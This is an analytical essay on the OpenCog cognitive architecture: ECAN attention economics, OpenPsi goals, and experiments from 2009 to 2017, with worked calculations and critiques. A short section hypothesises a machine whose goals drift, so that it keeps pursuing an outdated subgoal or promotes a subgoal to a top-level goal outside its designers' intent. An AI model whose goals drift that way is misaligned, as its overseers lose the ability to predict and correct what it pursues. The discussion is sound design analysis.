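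To update a link between two Atoms with positive STI, the system divides each Atom's STI by the recent maximum and multiplies the results. The ball and throw Atoms now stand at 0.95 and 0.485 of the maximum, so the product is about 0.46. The new weight is then:

new weight = ConjDecay × product + (1 − product) × old weight

The formula takes a weighted average of the old weight and another parameter, ConjDecay. If ConjDecay is 0.8 and the old weight was 0.4, the new weight is about 0.58, and repeated joint importance pulls the link towards 0.8. If one of the Atoms falls to an STI of zero, the product is also zero and the link's weight doesn't change. Links therefore don't fade merely because their Atoms stop being important together, and old links are removed mostly by forgetting.

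The next stage is diffusion, in which Atoms pass STI along these links. In the simpler version, only Atoms in the attentional focus do this. Ikle’ and colleagues also tried a random version, in which the probability that an Atom spreads its STI is:

(tanh(shape × (s − FocusBoundary)) + 1) / 2

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. An Atom at the boundary has a 50 per cent chance of spreading its STI. If *shape* is 0.1, an Atom 10 units above the boundary has about an 88 per cent chance, and one 10 units below has about 12 per cent. A larger value of *shape* makes the edge of the focus sharper.

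The MaxSpread parameter limits the proportion of its STI that an Atom can pass on in one step. Without it, an Atom with many strong links could pass on more STI than it has. The system builds a diffusion matrix, a table of how each Atom's STI would be divided between itself and the others. If an Atom's outgoing weights add up to more than MaxSpread, the system scales them down proportionally to that limit, and the Atom keeps the remaining STI.

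Suppose MaxSpread is 0.4, the ball and throw Atoms are both in the focus, and the link between them is the only one either has. The link's weight of 0.58 exceeds that cap, so each Atom passes on only 40 per cent. Before applying the matrix, the system subtracts the lowest STI in the network, here the cat's 4.2, from every Atom's STI. The ball Atom then passes on 40 per cent of 90.8, or 36.3, and the throw Atom passes on 40 per cent of 44.3, or 17.7. This moves a net 18.6 from ball to throw.

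| Atom | STI at start | Rent | Wages | STI before diffusion | STI after diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 100 | 15.0 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
| throw | 50 | 11.5 | 10 | 48.5 | 67.1 |
| cat | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Diffusion leaves the total STI unchanged but brings the two linked Atoms' values much closer together. The throw Atom lost STI in the exchange of rent and wages, but it ends the cycle with more than it started with because it is linked to a more important Atom.

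In 2006, Goertzel had given these payments a direction. If using A tended to cause the use of B, B would pay A, so that B would be more likely to be used in future. In Variant 1, a positive link has the same weight in both directions, and that weight depends only on the two Atoms being important together. This suits a memory, where any part of a pattern should bring back the rest. It is less suited to rewarding whatever made a success possible, because an Atom that merely accompanied a useful one can receive as much as an Atom that led to it.

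### Taxes and forgetting

Conserving the total supply doesn't keep it in the right place. The Atoms might together hold too much of the money, leaving the bank little for new wages. If their combined holdings leave a desired range, the system can adjust the rent parameter by the following rule:

Rent = recent stimulus awarded × Wage / recent number of Atoms in the focus

With 200 in recent wages and 20 Atoms in the focus, the parameter is 10. This recovers roughly what the bank has paid to the cue if the average Atom in the focus pays about 10. An Atom with 37 per cent of the recent maximum pays exactly 10. The rule does not account for the second 200 that the bank pays to Atoms outside the cue under the printed wage formula.

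The system can also impose a tax. It works out how far the Atoms' combined STI is from the middle of the desired range, divides the difference by the number of Atoms and subtracts the result from each. If 1,000 Atoms together hold 2,000 more than the middle of the range, each loses 2. This is 2 per cent of an Atom's STI if it has 100, but half if it has 4.

LTI has its own rent and wage equations. In the 2006 design, an Atom's LTI rent could also depend on how much memory it used, so a large program would need to be more useful than a small one to stay in memory. When the system needed space, it would remove the Atoms with the lowest LTI from working memory, starting with any in debt. Variant 1 forgets a fixed percentage of the links with the lowest LTI in each cycle. This rule is simple, but it removes links even when memory is plentiful, so it can discard a link that would have been useful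 later.

### The convergence proof for Variant 1

Ideally, the system's importance values settle on the right memory after it receives a cue. Ikle’ and colleagues state a theorem that, for suitable values of *shape*, ECAN's dynamics converge to an attracting fixed point, a state that the system approaches from nearby states and stays in once it arrives.

In their proof, the function f represents the rent and wage stage, with wages held constant, and g is the tanh formula for the probability that an Atom spreads its STI. They apply f and then g, and calculate how much the result changes when s changes slightly. They find that if the recent maximum is above 20 and *shape* is between 0 and 2, the result always changes less than s does. They then apply the contraction mapping theorem. By this theorem, if a function always brings two numbers closer together by at least some fixed proportion, and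 never leaves a given interval, applying it repeatedly leads to a single point.

This argument covers only one number, s. It leaves out other Atoms, Hebbian links and the diffusion matrix, and it treats the recent maximum as fixed, so it doesn't prove that the whole network converges.

The proof doesn't accurately describe a single Atom either. The function g gives a probability, but the proof treats it as the Atom's next STI. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the supposed fixed point would be an STI of at most 1, whereas the Atoms in the example have STIs of up to 100. The proof also omits the rent parameter from f, although a high enough rent could make an Atom's STI overshoot and change the calculation.

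A direct calculation gives a more believable result for one Atom. Suppose it always earns 10, the rent parameter is 10 and the recent maximum STI stays at 100. Its STI then settles at about 37, where its rent equals its wages, because it pays more than it earns above that level and less below it.

But the recent maximum won't stay fixed if the Atom is itself the most important one in the network. That Atom pays a rent of about 15.0 whether its STI is 100 or 100,000, because the formula depends only on its STI relative to the maximum. If it regularly earns 16, rent alone will never stop its growth. Taxes, diffusion, a change in the rent parameter or an empty bank might stop it, but the proof includes none of these. Ikle’ and colleagues reported that Variant 1 had performed acceptably in their memory experiments, and it may well converge under many conditions, but their theorem doesn't establish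 which ones.

### Variant 2 and the balanced economy

In Variant 2, Ikle’ and colleagues tried to build convergence into the rules. They compared the STI each Atom receives during a cycle (IN) with the STI it pays (OUT). AVDIFF is the average size of this gap over all Atoms. When AVDIFF is zero, every Atom receives exactly what it pays, so no Atom's STI changes.

AVDIFF is meant to be a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs until the system settles. The height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl behaves roughly this way if friction is strong enough. Some steps here are random, so Ikle’ and colleagues claim only that AVDIFF is a stochastic Lyapunov function, one that tends to fall.

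The system begins the cycle by collecting rent as in Variant 1. It then measures how much the rent has increased the imbalance and pays out slightly more than that as welfare. Atoms that have paid more than they received get welfare in proportion to their deficits, but never more than they need to break even. If the deficits are too small to absorb the money, the system can cut rents instead.

The system treats wages in the opposite way. After paying them, it measures the increase in imbalance and taxes Atoms that have received more than they paid. If their surpluses cannot cover the tax, the system can reduce wages.

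For example, Atom A has received 10 and paid 16, while Atom B has received 12 and paid 10. Their gaps are 6 and 2, so AVDIFF is 4. Welfare of 3 reduces A's gap to 3, and a tax of 1 reduces B's gap to 1, so AVDIFF falls to 2.

The welfare of 3 reduced the total gap by 3 but the average by only 1.5. In a network of 1,000 Atoms, the same welfare would reduce the average by 0.003. The scheme therefore works as intended only if the system measures the increase in imbalance as a total over all Atoms. Ikle’ and colleagues define the increase using AVDIFF, an average, but also call it a "total amount", so it is unclear which measure they intend.

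Diffusion could undo the progress, so Variant 2 controls it too. If diffusion has raised AVDIFF so far in the round, the system randomly chooses an Atom whose spreading would lower it. If diffusion has lowered AVDIFF, the system chooses one whose spreading would raise it. No Atom spreads its STI twice in a round. These choices should keep AVDIFF roughly constant during diffusion if a suitable Atom is available each time. Ikle’ and colleagues outlined the convergence proof and left the details for a later publication.

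They also wanted to show that a stored memory would be an attractor, a stable state in which the focus contains exactly that memory's Atoms. They suggested it would be enough to show that this state persists once reached, and deferred that proof as well. But persistence alone wouldn't make it an attractor. A marble can stay balanced on top of an upturned bowl, but a slight push sends it away. A memory has to recover from small errors because its cue will usually contain some.

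Even a complete proof would do little to show whether the system was attending to the right things. AVDIFF can be zero when a useless Atom has most of the STI, if its income and expenses match. Ikle' and colleagues noted that convergence isn't always desirable, and they included settings that turn off the requirement to let the network develop more freely. A machine playing fetch, for example, has to detect when the ball moves, so its attention should settle only temporarily.

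### Where goals enter

AVDIFF is the closest these equations come to a quantity for the whole system to minimize, but it measures whether accounts balance, not which outcomes are good. The other equations don't specify which outcomes are good either, and would work the same way whether a machine's goal was to find eggs or hide them. Goals can affect attention only by changing which Atoms receive stimulus or money.

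Ikle' and colleagues illustrate this with probabilistic inference. The inference process chooses each step at random, favouring steps whose Atoms have high STI. It then rewards the Atoms involved with both currencies, in proportion to the step's usefulness, and the ECAN updates importance across the network before the next choice. If a group of Atoms has often been useful together, rewarding a few of them should raise the STI of the rest in time for the next steps. Ikle' and colleagues found this effect intuitively clear but had not yet experimented on it systematically.

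In their example, a step is useful if it increases the system's confidence in what it knows. That is a reasonable measure for an inference process, but greater confidence doesn't necessarily help with a goal. If a machine were trying to catch a ball, its Atoms could gain a lot of importance by making it more certain of the ball's colour, even if that didn't help it catch the ball.

In Goertzel's 2006 design, MindAgents paid for processor time and earned money by contributing to the system's goals, so the more useful ones could do more work. In *Economic Attention Allocation*, the developer ferrouswheel described similar wages for Atoms and agents whose tasks help OpenCog achieve its goals, and marked the feature as implemented. But according to an OpenCog wiki page that Vepstas quoted in July 2008, the software tracked only the importance of Atoms. Tracking the importance of MindAgents and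 rewarding them for achieving goals were part of the overall design, so an important part of the connection between goals and attention was still missing at that time.

The ECAN equations published in 2009 have no term for an Atom's role in actions related to current goals. They would spread importance according to that role only if MindAgents gave more stimulus to Atoms that had helped with those goals. Later summaries can make the connection between goals and importance sound more direct than it was. Goertzel and colleagues, for example, describe the equations as spreading importance according to Atoms' roles in such actions.

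Goertzel's *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) compares this spreading of importance with dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions by solving smaller parts of the problem first. Working out the best path for attention this way would be "insanely expensive", so OpenCog uses a crude approximation that takes little computation. The comparison makes attention allocation look more like maximization, but identifying the best path requires first deciding what attention is supposed to achieve, and the ECAN equations don't specify that.

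Goertzel also gave top-level goals a more direct influence. In the 2006 design, the central bank would give each goal the STI that programmers had allotted to it. The goals would also need some LTI so that the system didn't forget them. The STI allotments determine how much processing each goal can get, but they aren't utilities. Giving one goal 60 units and another 40 doesn't determine how much success at one is worth relative to success at the other, since an important goal might need much less processing than a minor one. Goertzel called a goal's promises of STI to its subgoals and procedures "requests for service".

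## From top-level goals to actions in OpenCogPrime, 2008 to 2014

To act usefully on requests for service, the machine must be able to tell which actions serve its goals. In the design that Ikle’ and colleagues summarized in 2009, probabilistic links in the shared store record how useful each procedure is for a goal. In *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2014), Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller explained how the machine would learn these links and use them to choose actions. The OpenCog software of the time implemented only part of this design.

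### Rules that connect procedures to goals

The machine chooses its actions by means of rules of this form:

Context & Procedure → Goal

Such a rule means that if the machine runs the procedure in that context, it will achieve the goal with some probability. The context is a condition the machine can check. In one of the book's examples, the context is that Bob has told the machine to do something, the procedure is to do it, and the goal is to please Bob. The rule has a strength of 0.9, so the machine expects to please Bob nine times out of ten. The machine's confidence in that estimate is also 0.9.

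An action's chance of success can depend heavily on the context. Suppose that asking Bob for a picture works 80 per cent of the time when he is nearby and never works when he isn't. If he is nearby a quarter of the time, a rule that ignored the context would put the chance of success at 20 per cent, which is too low when he is nearby and too high when he isn't.

In the formal version of the rule, the links measure "attraction", which is how much more strongly A implies B than the absence of A does. If Bob smiles nine minutes out of ten whether or not the machine waves at him, a smile follows a wave with probability 0.9, but there is almost no attraction between waving and smiling, so the machine has no reason to wave. An expected-utility maximizer would reach the same conclusion by comparing waving with doing nothing.

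The system can estimate the strength of a rule from experience, for example by checking its memories of what happened when Bob gave instructions. If it has few such memories, it can reason by analogy with other people who have given it instructions. It can also use what Bob has said about himself, if he usually describes himself accurately.

OpenCogPrime also needs to find procedures in the first place. Suppose a machine has the goal of copying a pyramid it has seen in a picture, and it can pick up and place a single block but has not learned to build anything. It could try construction programs more or less at random, using MOSES or hill-climbing, which makes small changes to a program and keeps those that help. A machine with more building experience could reason that it should start with the base and add layers, each slightly smaller than the one below.

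Subgoals come from the same kind of inference. If one of the machine's top-level goals is to experience new things, it may infer that this goal is largely satisfied whenever Bob gives it a picture, and it can then adopt "Bob gives me a picture" as a subgoal. The machine can't achieve this directly because it depends on Bob, so it needs a rule for the subgoal too. It may learn that saying "Show me a picture" often works when Bob is nearby.

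Some subgoals make sense only for a while. For example, a machine with the goal of getting rewards from teachers might adopt a subgoal of building surprising structures, if teachers often reward those. When a new person arrives with a bag of toys, the machine might briefly adopt a further subgoal of asking for a toy to build with.

In this design an Atom can be a goal to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much STI the system has promised it through requests for service. Much of the system's activity would also serve no explicit goal, so an observer who read the list of goals would not know everything the system was likely to do. Goertzel expected goal-directed activity and activity without an explicit goal to help each other. For example, a system that had spent time playing aimlessly with blocks would be better at building something when Bob asked for it.

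### Keeping a quantity within range

In a June 2012 message to the AGI mailing list, preserved in a reply by Stan (2012), Goertzel said that OpenCog's developers hard-coded some top-level goals and that the system then learned how to achieve them. He said these goals mostly required the system to keep some parameter between a lower and an upper limit. He thought that experiencing novelty and discovering new things were good goals for almost any system. For a character in a virtual world, the developers added getting energy (from batteries or food, for example), staying safe and interacting socially.

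A thermostat has a goal of the same form. It turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, whereas the machine that maximizes paperclips always tries to make more.

The OpenPsi component handled these goals. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues formalized part of Psi, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of the human mind, and used the result to control a virtual robot in a game. They also borrowed ideas from MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's software implementation of Dörner's theory.

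OpenPsi starts from "demands", such as energy or novelty. The software continually calculates how well the machine is meeting each demand, and each demand has a corresponding top-level goal, which Goertzel called an Ubergoal. The goal's STI indicates how urgent it is. While the demand is within its target range, the goal has no STI and the machine does not pursue it. If the demand moves out of range, the goal gains STI, which it can pass to subgoals and procedures. A machine in a room full of unfamiliar toys would therefore not seek novelty, but it might start once the toys became familiar.

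Every top-level goal can keep the maximum LTI even while satisfied. Goertzel and his co-authors called it "in a sense a sort of suicide" for a machine to delete its own top-level goals by accident.

The design also includes a node called Pleasure, which compares how well the machine is satisfying its top-level goals with how well it expected to. This requires combining the satisfaction of several goals into one number. One option is a power average, in which the system raises each goal's satisfaction to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Suppose one goal is 90 per cent satisfied and another 10 per cent. The power average is 0.5 if p is 1, about 0.64 if p is 2, and 0.4 if p is one half. If both goals are 50 per cent satisfied, it is 0.5 in every case. A high p therefore favours doing very well at one goal, while a low p favours balance. Goertzel and colleagues suggested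 that such choices could give systems different "personalities".

If the machine chose its actions to maximize this average, the average would be its utility function. But Pleasure also depends on expectations, so a machine in a bad situation that had expected worse could register more pleasure than one in a good situation that had expected exactly what it got. Pleasure also doesn't supply the STI used for actions, because every request for service can be traced back to a top-level goal.

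### Promises and payments

As in the 2006 design, the top-level goals get their STI from the central bank and pass it on through requests for service. Each request is a promise of STI. The recipient can exchange it for real STI when it comes due, but the goal can withdraw it at any time before then. A MindAgent makes and withdraws these promises for the goals.

The total supply of STI is normally fixed, but the system can promise more than it has. The book's example is a machine that needs energy. It could get a battery or find an electrical outlet, and it could find an outlet by remembering where it last saw one or by asking somebody.

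Suppose the energy goal has 50 units of STI. Getting a battery and finding an outlet are alternatives, so the system promises 50 to each. Finding an outlet can pass on its promise in the same way, with 50 for searching memory and 50 for asking somebody. But to ask somebody, the machine must both find a person and then ask the question, so these two subgoals share a promise and can claim no more than 50 between them.

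The system has now promised the same 50 units several times. If the memory search claims them first, the system cancels the promises to the alternatives. This has an advantage over dividing the STI in advance, because half might not be enough for either option. But it also favours whichever option is ready first, so a quick but unreliable method could take the STI before a better one is ready. The system therefore has to filter out poor methods earlier, when it selects goals and procedures.

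That stage works much as it did in 2006. The system still checks whether a procedure it has already selected would achieve a new goal, and this can produce free riders. Suppose the machine is walking to Bob to borrow a battery. Its goal of social interaction will benefit from the walk without funding it. If the machine then finds a battery on the floor, the energy goal can withdraw its funding. The walk will continue only if the social goal takes over the funding, so the system has to record every goal that relies on a procedure.

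When the system selects a procedure, the goal gives it a promise worth some or all of the goal's funds. Each part of the procedure exchanges some of this promise for STI to pay for processor time, then passes the rest to the next part. Anything left at the end goes back to the goal. A procedure that needs a lot of computation can therefore run only for a goal with plenty of STI.

These payments are for attempting a procedure, so a failed procedure requires the same payment as a successful one that uses the same processor time. Goals can also reward Atoms for helping them, which in the book they do using a common currency called "juju". Juju makes STI and LTI convertible into each other, which Goertzel's earlier design had ruled out.

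Another component decides which of the selected procedures to run together. For example, the machine might stack blocks while looking at Bob for signs of approval, if it can stack them without watching them all the time.

### Whether the top-level goals could change

The OpenCogPrime design did not let an immature system add, delete or modify its top-level goals. The designers thought that they might allow a more advanced system to do so, because changing one's goals is an important part of human psychology. But they warned that such changes could make the system's behaviour dramatically unpredictable, and that the science of how top-level goals change "basically does not exist at the moment".

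They did suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the system should consider making an Atom a top-level goal if it consistently receives large promises of STI and concerns something long-term. They thought this rule was not enough by itself and that the system should also put a lot of thought into any such change.

The machine's priorities could change even if its list of top-level goals did not. If some goals turned out to be much easier than others, it might stop pursuing the difficult ones. A subgoal that helped with several top-level goals could also collect promises of STI from all of them and end up with more STI than any of them.

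The machine's goals could also drift without it rewriting any of its own code, if it kept pursuing a subgoal after forgetting the reason for it. Suppose it learns to make Bob smile because Bob is a teacher who gives rewards when he is happy. If Bob later stops teaching and the machine has forgotten why his smile mattered, it may keep spending STI on making him smile, in the belief that this still helps it get rewards.

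Goertzel and colleagues considered this kind of drift very bad but thought they could avoid it by adjusting the system's parameters so that it devoted a lot of attention to checking whether its subgoals still served their purpose. But a system with many thousands of links would have to select which ones to check, and might easily miss a bad one if nothing in particular suggested a problem with it.

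The machine can recover from this mistake while Bob's smile is still a subgoal, because the subgoal loses its promised funding once the machine corrects the faulty link. If the machine had already promoted the smile to a top-level goal, correcting the link would make no difference. The suggested rule of thumb could cause this, because a subgoal that survives on an outdated link may also receive large promises for a long time. The system would have to find out why the promises were so large before it promoted the subgoal.

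### A choice between two procedures

An invented example shows how close this process comes to maximizing expected utility. Suppose a robot divides 100 units of STI between two goals, giving 60 to restoring its energy and 40 to finding something new. It has time for only one of two procedures. Procedure A is to search the shed for a battery, which has a 0.5 chance of restoring its energy and a 0.1 chance of turning up something new. Procedure B is to follow Bob into the next room, for which the corresponding chances are 0.2 and 0.6.

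A natural way to compare A and B is to multiply each chance of success by the goal's weight and add the results. As the battery runs down and energy becomes more urgent, the weights might change to 80 and 20.

| Weights (energy, novelty) | A: search the shed | B: follow Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1 = 34 | 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.6 = 36 |
| 80, 20 | 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 42 | 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 28 |

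At first the robot narrowly prefers to follow Bob, but once its battery is low it strongly prefers to search the shed.

For any fixed pair of weights, this is an expected-utility calculation. With the first pair, the robot assigns a utility of 60 to restoring its energy, 40 to finding something new, 100 to doing both and 0 to doing neither. The expected utility doesn't depend on whether the two successes tend to happen together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The example leaves out effort, but the robot could subtract a penalty for it from each score.

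In his 2012 overview of the design, Goertzel wrote that the machine would run the procedures it believed were most likely to work towards its goals in the current context. He described goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that looks like an attempt to maximize some reasonably simple function.

The book's method isn't quite the same as adding up the scores, because the system selects a goal first and then a procedure for that goal. The book does not specify a formula for this. If the robot multiplied each goal's weight by its best available chance of success, then with the original weights energy would score 60 × 0.5 = 30 and novelty would score 40 × 0.6 = 24. The robot would choose energy and search the shed, even though following Bob has the higher total. This calculation leaves out the 12 points that following Bob earns from its small chance of restoring energy. In this example, the two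 methods disagree whenever energy has between about 55 and 62 of the 100 units.

The robot could avoid this mistake by scoring every procedure against every goal, but that would take much more computation if it had thousands of procedures and hundreds of subgoals. Choosing a goal first reduces the computation but will sometimes lead to a worse choice.

### Where the design departs from maximization

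A robot whose only goal is to keep its energy within a range can still be a maximizer. Its utility function can assign 1 to every outcome in which its energy is within range and 0 to every other outcome, and the robot can then maximize its chance of staying in range.

OpenPsi gives no weight to a goal that the machine has already satisfied. Suppose a robot has the goal of keeping its charge between 40 and 80 per cent, and its charge is now 41 per cent. The energy goal has no short-term importance (STI), so the novelty goal gets all 100 units. The robot might then set off on a long walk that will use up 20 per cent of its charge, because the effect on its charge has no weight in the choice. Energy starts to matter again only when the charge drops below 40 per cent, and by then the robot may be far from an outlet. An expected-utility maximizer with the same target range would take this into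 account before setting off.

Goertzel and colleagues expected a top-level goal to measure the average satisfaction of a demand over some period. As a partial remedy, they suggested separate short-term and long-term goals for the same demand. A long-term energy goal could still be urgent when the charge was at 41, and would give the robot a reason to recharge first. The two kinds of goal would sometimes conflict. A machine whose goal is to please Bob by surprising him, for example, can show him something now or study for a month to surprise him much more later. Goertzel and colleagues did not think this conflict had an easy solution.

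Long-term goals also weaken the contrast with the paperclip machine. A robot whose goal is to have enough energy today needs one battery. If its goal is to be sure of having enough energy for the next ten years, each extra battery helps, even the hundredth, though by less each time. The upper limit on its charge doesn't limit how many batteries it has a reason to collect. Other goals or the effort involved might make it stop.

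Limited search is another reason the machine would not always maximize. Suppose a Procedure C would give the robot a 0.7 chance of achieving each goal. It would score 70 with either pair of weights, far more than A or B. But if neither inference nor MOSES discovers it, the robot will choose between A and B. The robot also needs to predict what each procedure will lead to, which means estimating how the world will respond, how the robot could respond to that, and so on. It rarely has time to do this by careful inference, so it needs a simplified model of the world that gives quick answers.

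Min Jiang, who co-wrote *OpenPsi*, observed that one could treat this problem as a game between the machine and the world. The machine would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own. According to the book, this calculation would be hopelessly slow unless the machine could reduce the world's possible responses to a few important features. The machine also doesn't need to find the best strategy for something like a pile of blocks, which isn't trying to do well at anything. It only needs to predict what the blocks will do and choose its best response, which again means maximizing expected utility. Because its time is limited, the machine would often fail to find the best action, but it could still be trying to maximize something.

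The change in weights looks like stronger evidence against a utility function. In the example, the robot reverses its preference between A and B, although their chances of success stay the same. But the robot's situation has changed. Somebody who chooses food over water at noon and water over food after a long run isn't being inconsistent, because how much water is worth depends on how thirsty they are. In the same way, the robot's utility function can depend on its charge:

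U = w(charge) × E + (100 − w(charge)) × N

Here E is 1 if the robot restores its energy and 0 otherwise, and N is 1 if it finds something new and 0 otherwise. w is 60 when the battery is half full and 80 when it is nearly empty. This single function fits both choices in the table, and it stays the same as the charge changes. An observer could work out roughly how w varies by watching the robot for a few days, and then use the function to predict what the robot would do later.

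It is harder to find such a function if the weights depend on more than the robot's present situation. OpenPsi's selection threshold setting gives extra STI in each cycle to the goals that had the most in the previous one. This could help keep the robot from switching back and forth between goals. But two robots with the same charge, in the same room, could then choose differently because they had been pursuing different goals a moment earlier. A utility function could take those earlier goals into account too, but the more of the robot's history it has to include, the closer it comes to fitting any behaviour at all.

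A different problem arises when the robot can predict that its weights will change. Suppose they are 60 and 40 now and will be 80 and 20 by the time it reaches the next room. If the robot plans with its present weights, it will follow Bob, turn around at the door and walk back to the shed. A maximizer with the fixed function above would expect its charge to fall, and if it knew that it would turn back, it would go straight to the shed to avoid the extra walk. The rule that ties a goal's STI to its urgency doesn't specify which weights the robot should use for planning, so the robot might behave in either way.

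## What experiments with the running code showed, 2009 to 2017

OpenCog's developers tested parts of this design, mostly one at a time. Some experiments tested whether the right Atoms gained importance, and others tested whether a virtual robot's emotions suited its situation. In the attention experiments, the experimenters chose which Atoms to stimulate, either by hand or with a fixed rule, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well goals would direct attention.

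The state of the code helps to explain why the developers began with a memory test, which they could run straight away because it needed no inference or goals. In October 2008, Goertzel told OpenCog's mailing list that attention allocation was new code, whereas the inference system, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), might still be partway through its move from Novamente. Another developer replied that PLN compiled and ran but "just doesn't work right yet". According to other messages on the list, the project already had a program that imitated a Hopfield network and was collecting results from it.

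### Recalling a pattern from a noisy cue

Ikle’ and colleagues tested Variant 1 of their equations as an associative memory. They imprinted each memory by stimulating a chosen set of nodes during the same period, then tested recall from a noisy cue. They measured how many memories the network could retrieve with high accuracy and compared this capacity with that of a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links.

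The two capacities were generally comparable, but only if the experimenters tuned the ECAN so that a whole memory fitted into the attentional focus. This makes sense because, in the simpler version of the rules for spreading importance, nodes outside the focus cannot pass on any STI. If a memory has 50 nodes and the focus has room for 30, the other 20 do nothing to hold the pattern together.

Ikle' and colleagues thought OpenCog's memories would usually be small enough. In a typical Hopfield experiment, a memory takes up a fifth to a half of the network, or 200 to 500 nodes out of 1,000. They expected OpenCog's memories to be ten or a hundred times smaller, so a network of that size would need to hold patterns of 2 to 50 nodes. They left the detailed results for a later publication and gave no capacity figures, so it is hard to judge how close "comparable" was or how much tuning it took.

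They also reported a preliminary result that map formation raised the network's capacity above what the ECAN achieved alone. Map formation creates a new node to represent a pattern on which the network often settles. This could also help reasoning, because the inference system can work with a single node for "things to do with fetch" much more easily than with a loose cluster of fifty nodes.

In these tests, the experimenters chose both the memories and the cues. The results support the claim that STI can bring back the rest of a pattern once something has stimulated part of it. The tests did not examine whether a machine can work out for itself which part to stimulate, as it must when pursuing a goal.

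*Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation via Information Geometry* (2011) adapted a learning method called the natural gradient in another attempt to improve the network. Ordinary gradient learning adjusts a network's numbers in whichever direction improves its performance fastest. It treats a change of 0.1 as equally large wherever it occurs, whereas the natural gradient measures the size of a change by how much it alters the network's behaviour. The paper reported a "dramatic improvement" in the effectiveness of attention allocation on small examples.

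### Inference without distractions

OpenCog's designers mainly wanted attention to keep inference from exploring hopeless chains of reasoning. Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, tried ECAN and PLN together on two problems commonly used to test Markov logic networks, a rival method that attaches weights to logical rules.

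The first was the "smokes" problem. The system receives some facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom, and rules linking friendship to smoking and smoking to cancer. It then estimates each person's probability of cancer. PLN worked by backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for facts and rules that could answer it.

| Person | PLN's estimate | Markov logic network's estimate |
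|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

PLN ranked the four people in nearly the same order, but it did not distinguish Bob from Frank. So by 2014 the inference code worked, at least on small problems.

The second problem was to sort research papers into categories using their authors and citations. The full version has 15 rules, about 51,000 entities and 430,000 pieces of evidence. A reduced version has 1,000 pieces of evidence. Human raters agree with one another on 72 per cent of the papers. Simple statistical methods reach 66 per cent, and Markov logic networks do about as well. Harrigan and colleagues gave no corresponding figure for PLN.

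They called their attempts to help PLN with ECAN "more educational than successful". ECAN added little on either problem. They suggested, plausibly, that this was because almost everything in the smokes problem bears on the answer, which leaves little for attention to filter out. They predicted that ECAN would help if they added a lot of irrelevant information about the people in the smokes problem, or if the paper-sorting system also had to handle the words in each paper, only some of which are clues to its category.

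### Inference with distractions

Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested the first prediction in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*. They added a variable number of random smokers to the smokes problem and gave each five random associates, so adding 20 smokers also added 100 associates. They gave each added statement that somebody smoked a strength of 0.2 and each added friendship a strength of 0.85.

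This time PLN used forward chaining, which starts from known facts and derives what follows from them. In each cycle, PLN took five inference steps, and then the ECAN updated and spread importance once. PLN chose its starting Atoms by tournament selection, which compares a few candidates and tends to pick the one with the highest STI.

A conclusion earned STI by being surprising. The system compared "Bob smokes", for example, with how often the people it knew about smoked in general. It measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It then stretched the result:

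surprisingness = JSD × 10^JSD

A conclusion with a divergence of 0.1 scores about 0.13, and one with a divergence of 0.5 scores about 1.58, more than twelve times as much. Goertzel and colleagues admitted that they had no theoretical reason for this formula but found that it worked.

They counted the cycles PLN needed to reach the right conclusions about Anna, Bob, Edward and Frank, and averaged the counts over 100 runs. The results were somewhat erratic, but beyond a very low level of noise, the number of cycles stayed in about the same range as they added more people. Without ECAN, forward chaining did not find the conclusions once there was appreciable noise, though it presumably would have eventually.

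This is the best evidence that the attention economy could do something useful, but the experiment compared it with a weak baseline, unguided forward chaining, which picks at random from all the facts it has. Backward chaining, which had handled the original problem in 2014, would start from the question of whether Edward has cancer and might ignore most of the strangers without ECAN. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of rewarding surprise from the effect of spreading importance along links. A much simpler program that kept a list of its most surprising conclusions and reasoned from those first might have done as well.

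The noise also suited the method, which directs attention to surprising facts. All the strangers had the same strengths for smoking and for friendship, so little about them was surprising, and the relevant facts stood out. Real distractions are often surprising. If the added facts had included a stranger who smoked far more than everybody else, the method would have directed attention to that stranger.

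Surprise is a poor substitute for a goal for the same reason. Suppose a machine's goal is to find out whether Anna is at risk, and Edward's case is more unusual than hers. The rule would still give more STI to conclusions about Edward than to conclusions about Anna. It fits a machine whose only goal is to discover new things, which was one of the top-level goals Goertzel favoured. But the experimenters had built that goal into the stimulus formula, and no goal Atom gave out any STI.

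Goertzel and colleagues also had to change the economy to make it work. The attentional focus had no size limit and sometimes grew so large that inference became slow and noisy, so they capped it at 30 Atoms. Rent and wages could also stay out of balance until the central bank's reserves were far from their starting level. This made the system erratic, so they recalculated the rent in every cycle.

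The cap may be a drawback on problems larger than the smokes problem. The memory tests had worked only when a whole memory fitted into the focus. Links count as Atoms too, so 30 Atoms can represent only a few statements and the things they are about. A plan for building a pyramid out of blocks could easily need more than 30 Atoms.

### Emotions in a virtual robot

Cai, Goertzel and colleagues separately tested OpenPsi, the component that handled the robot's demands. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* (2012), they ran simulations in which emotions emerged from an agent's interaction with its environment. The following year, Cai and colleagues tested a virtual robot in three scenarios in a game world inspired by Minecraft, and reported that its emotions fitted the circumstances quite well.

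Both studies also looked for three phases that Lewis's dynamic theory of emotions predicts: something triggers an emotion, the emotion strengthens itself, and then it settles into a stable state. The first study found "hints" of these phases, and the second reported evidence of all three.

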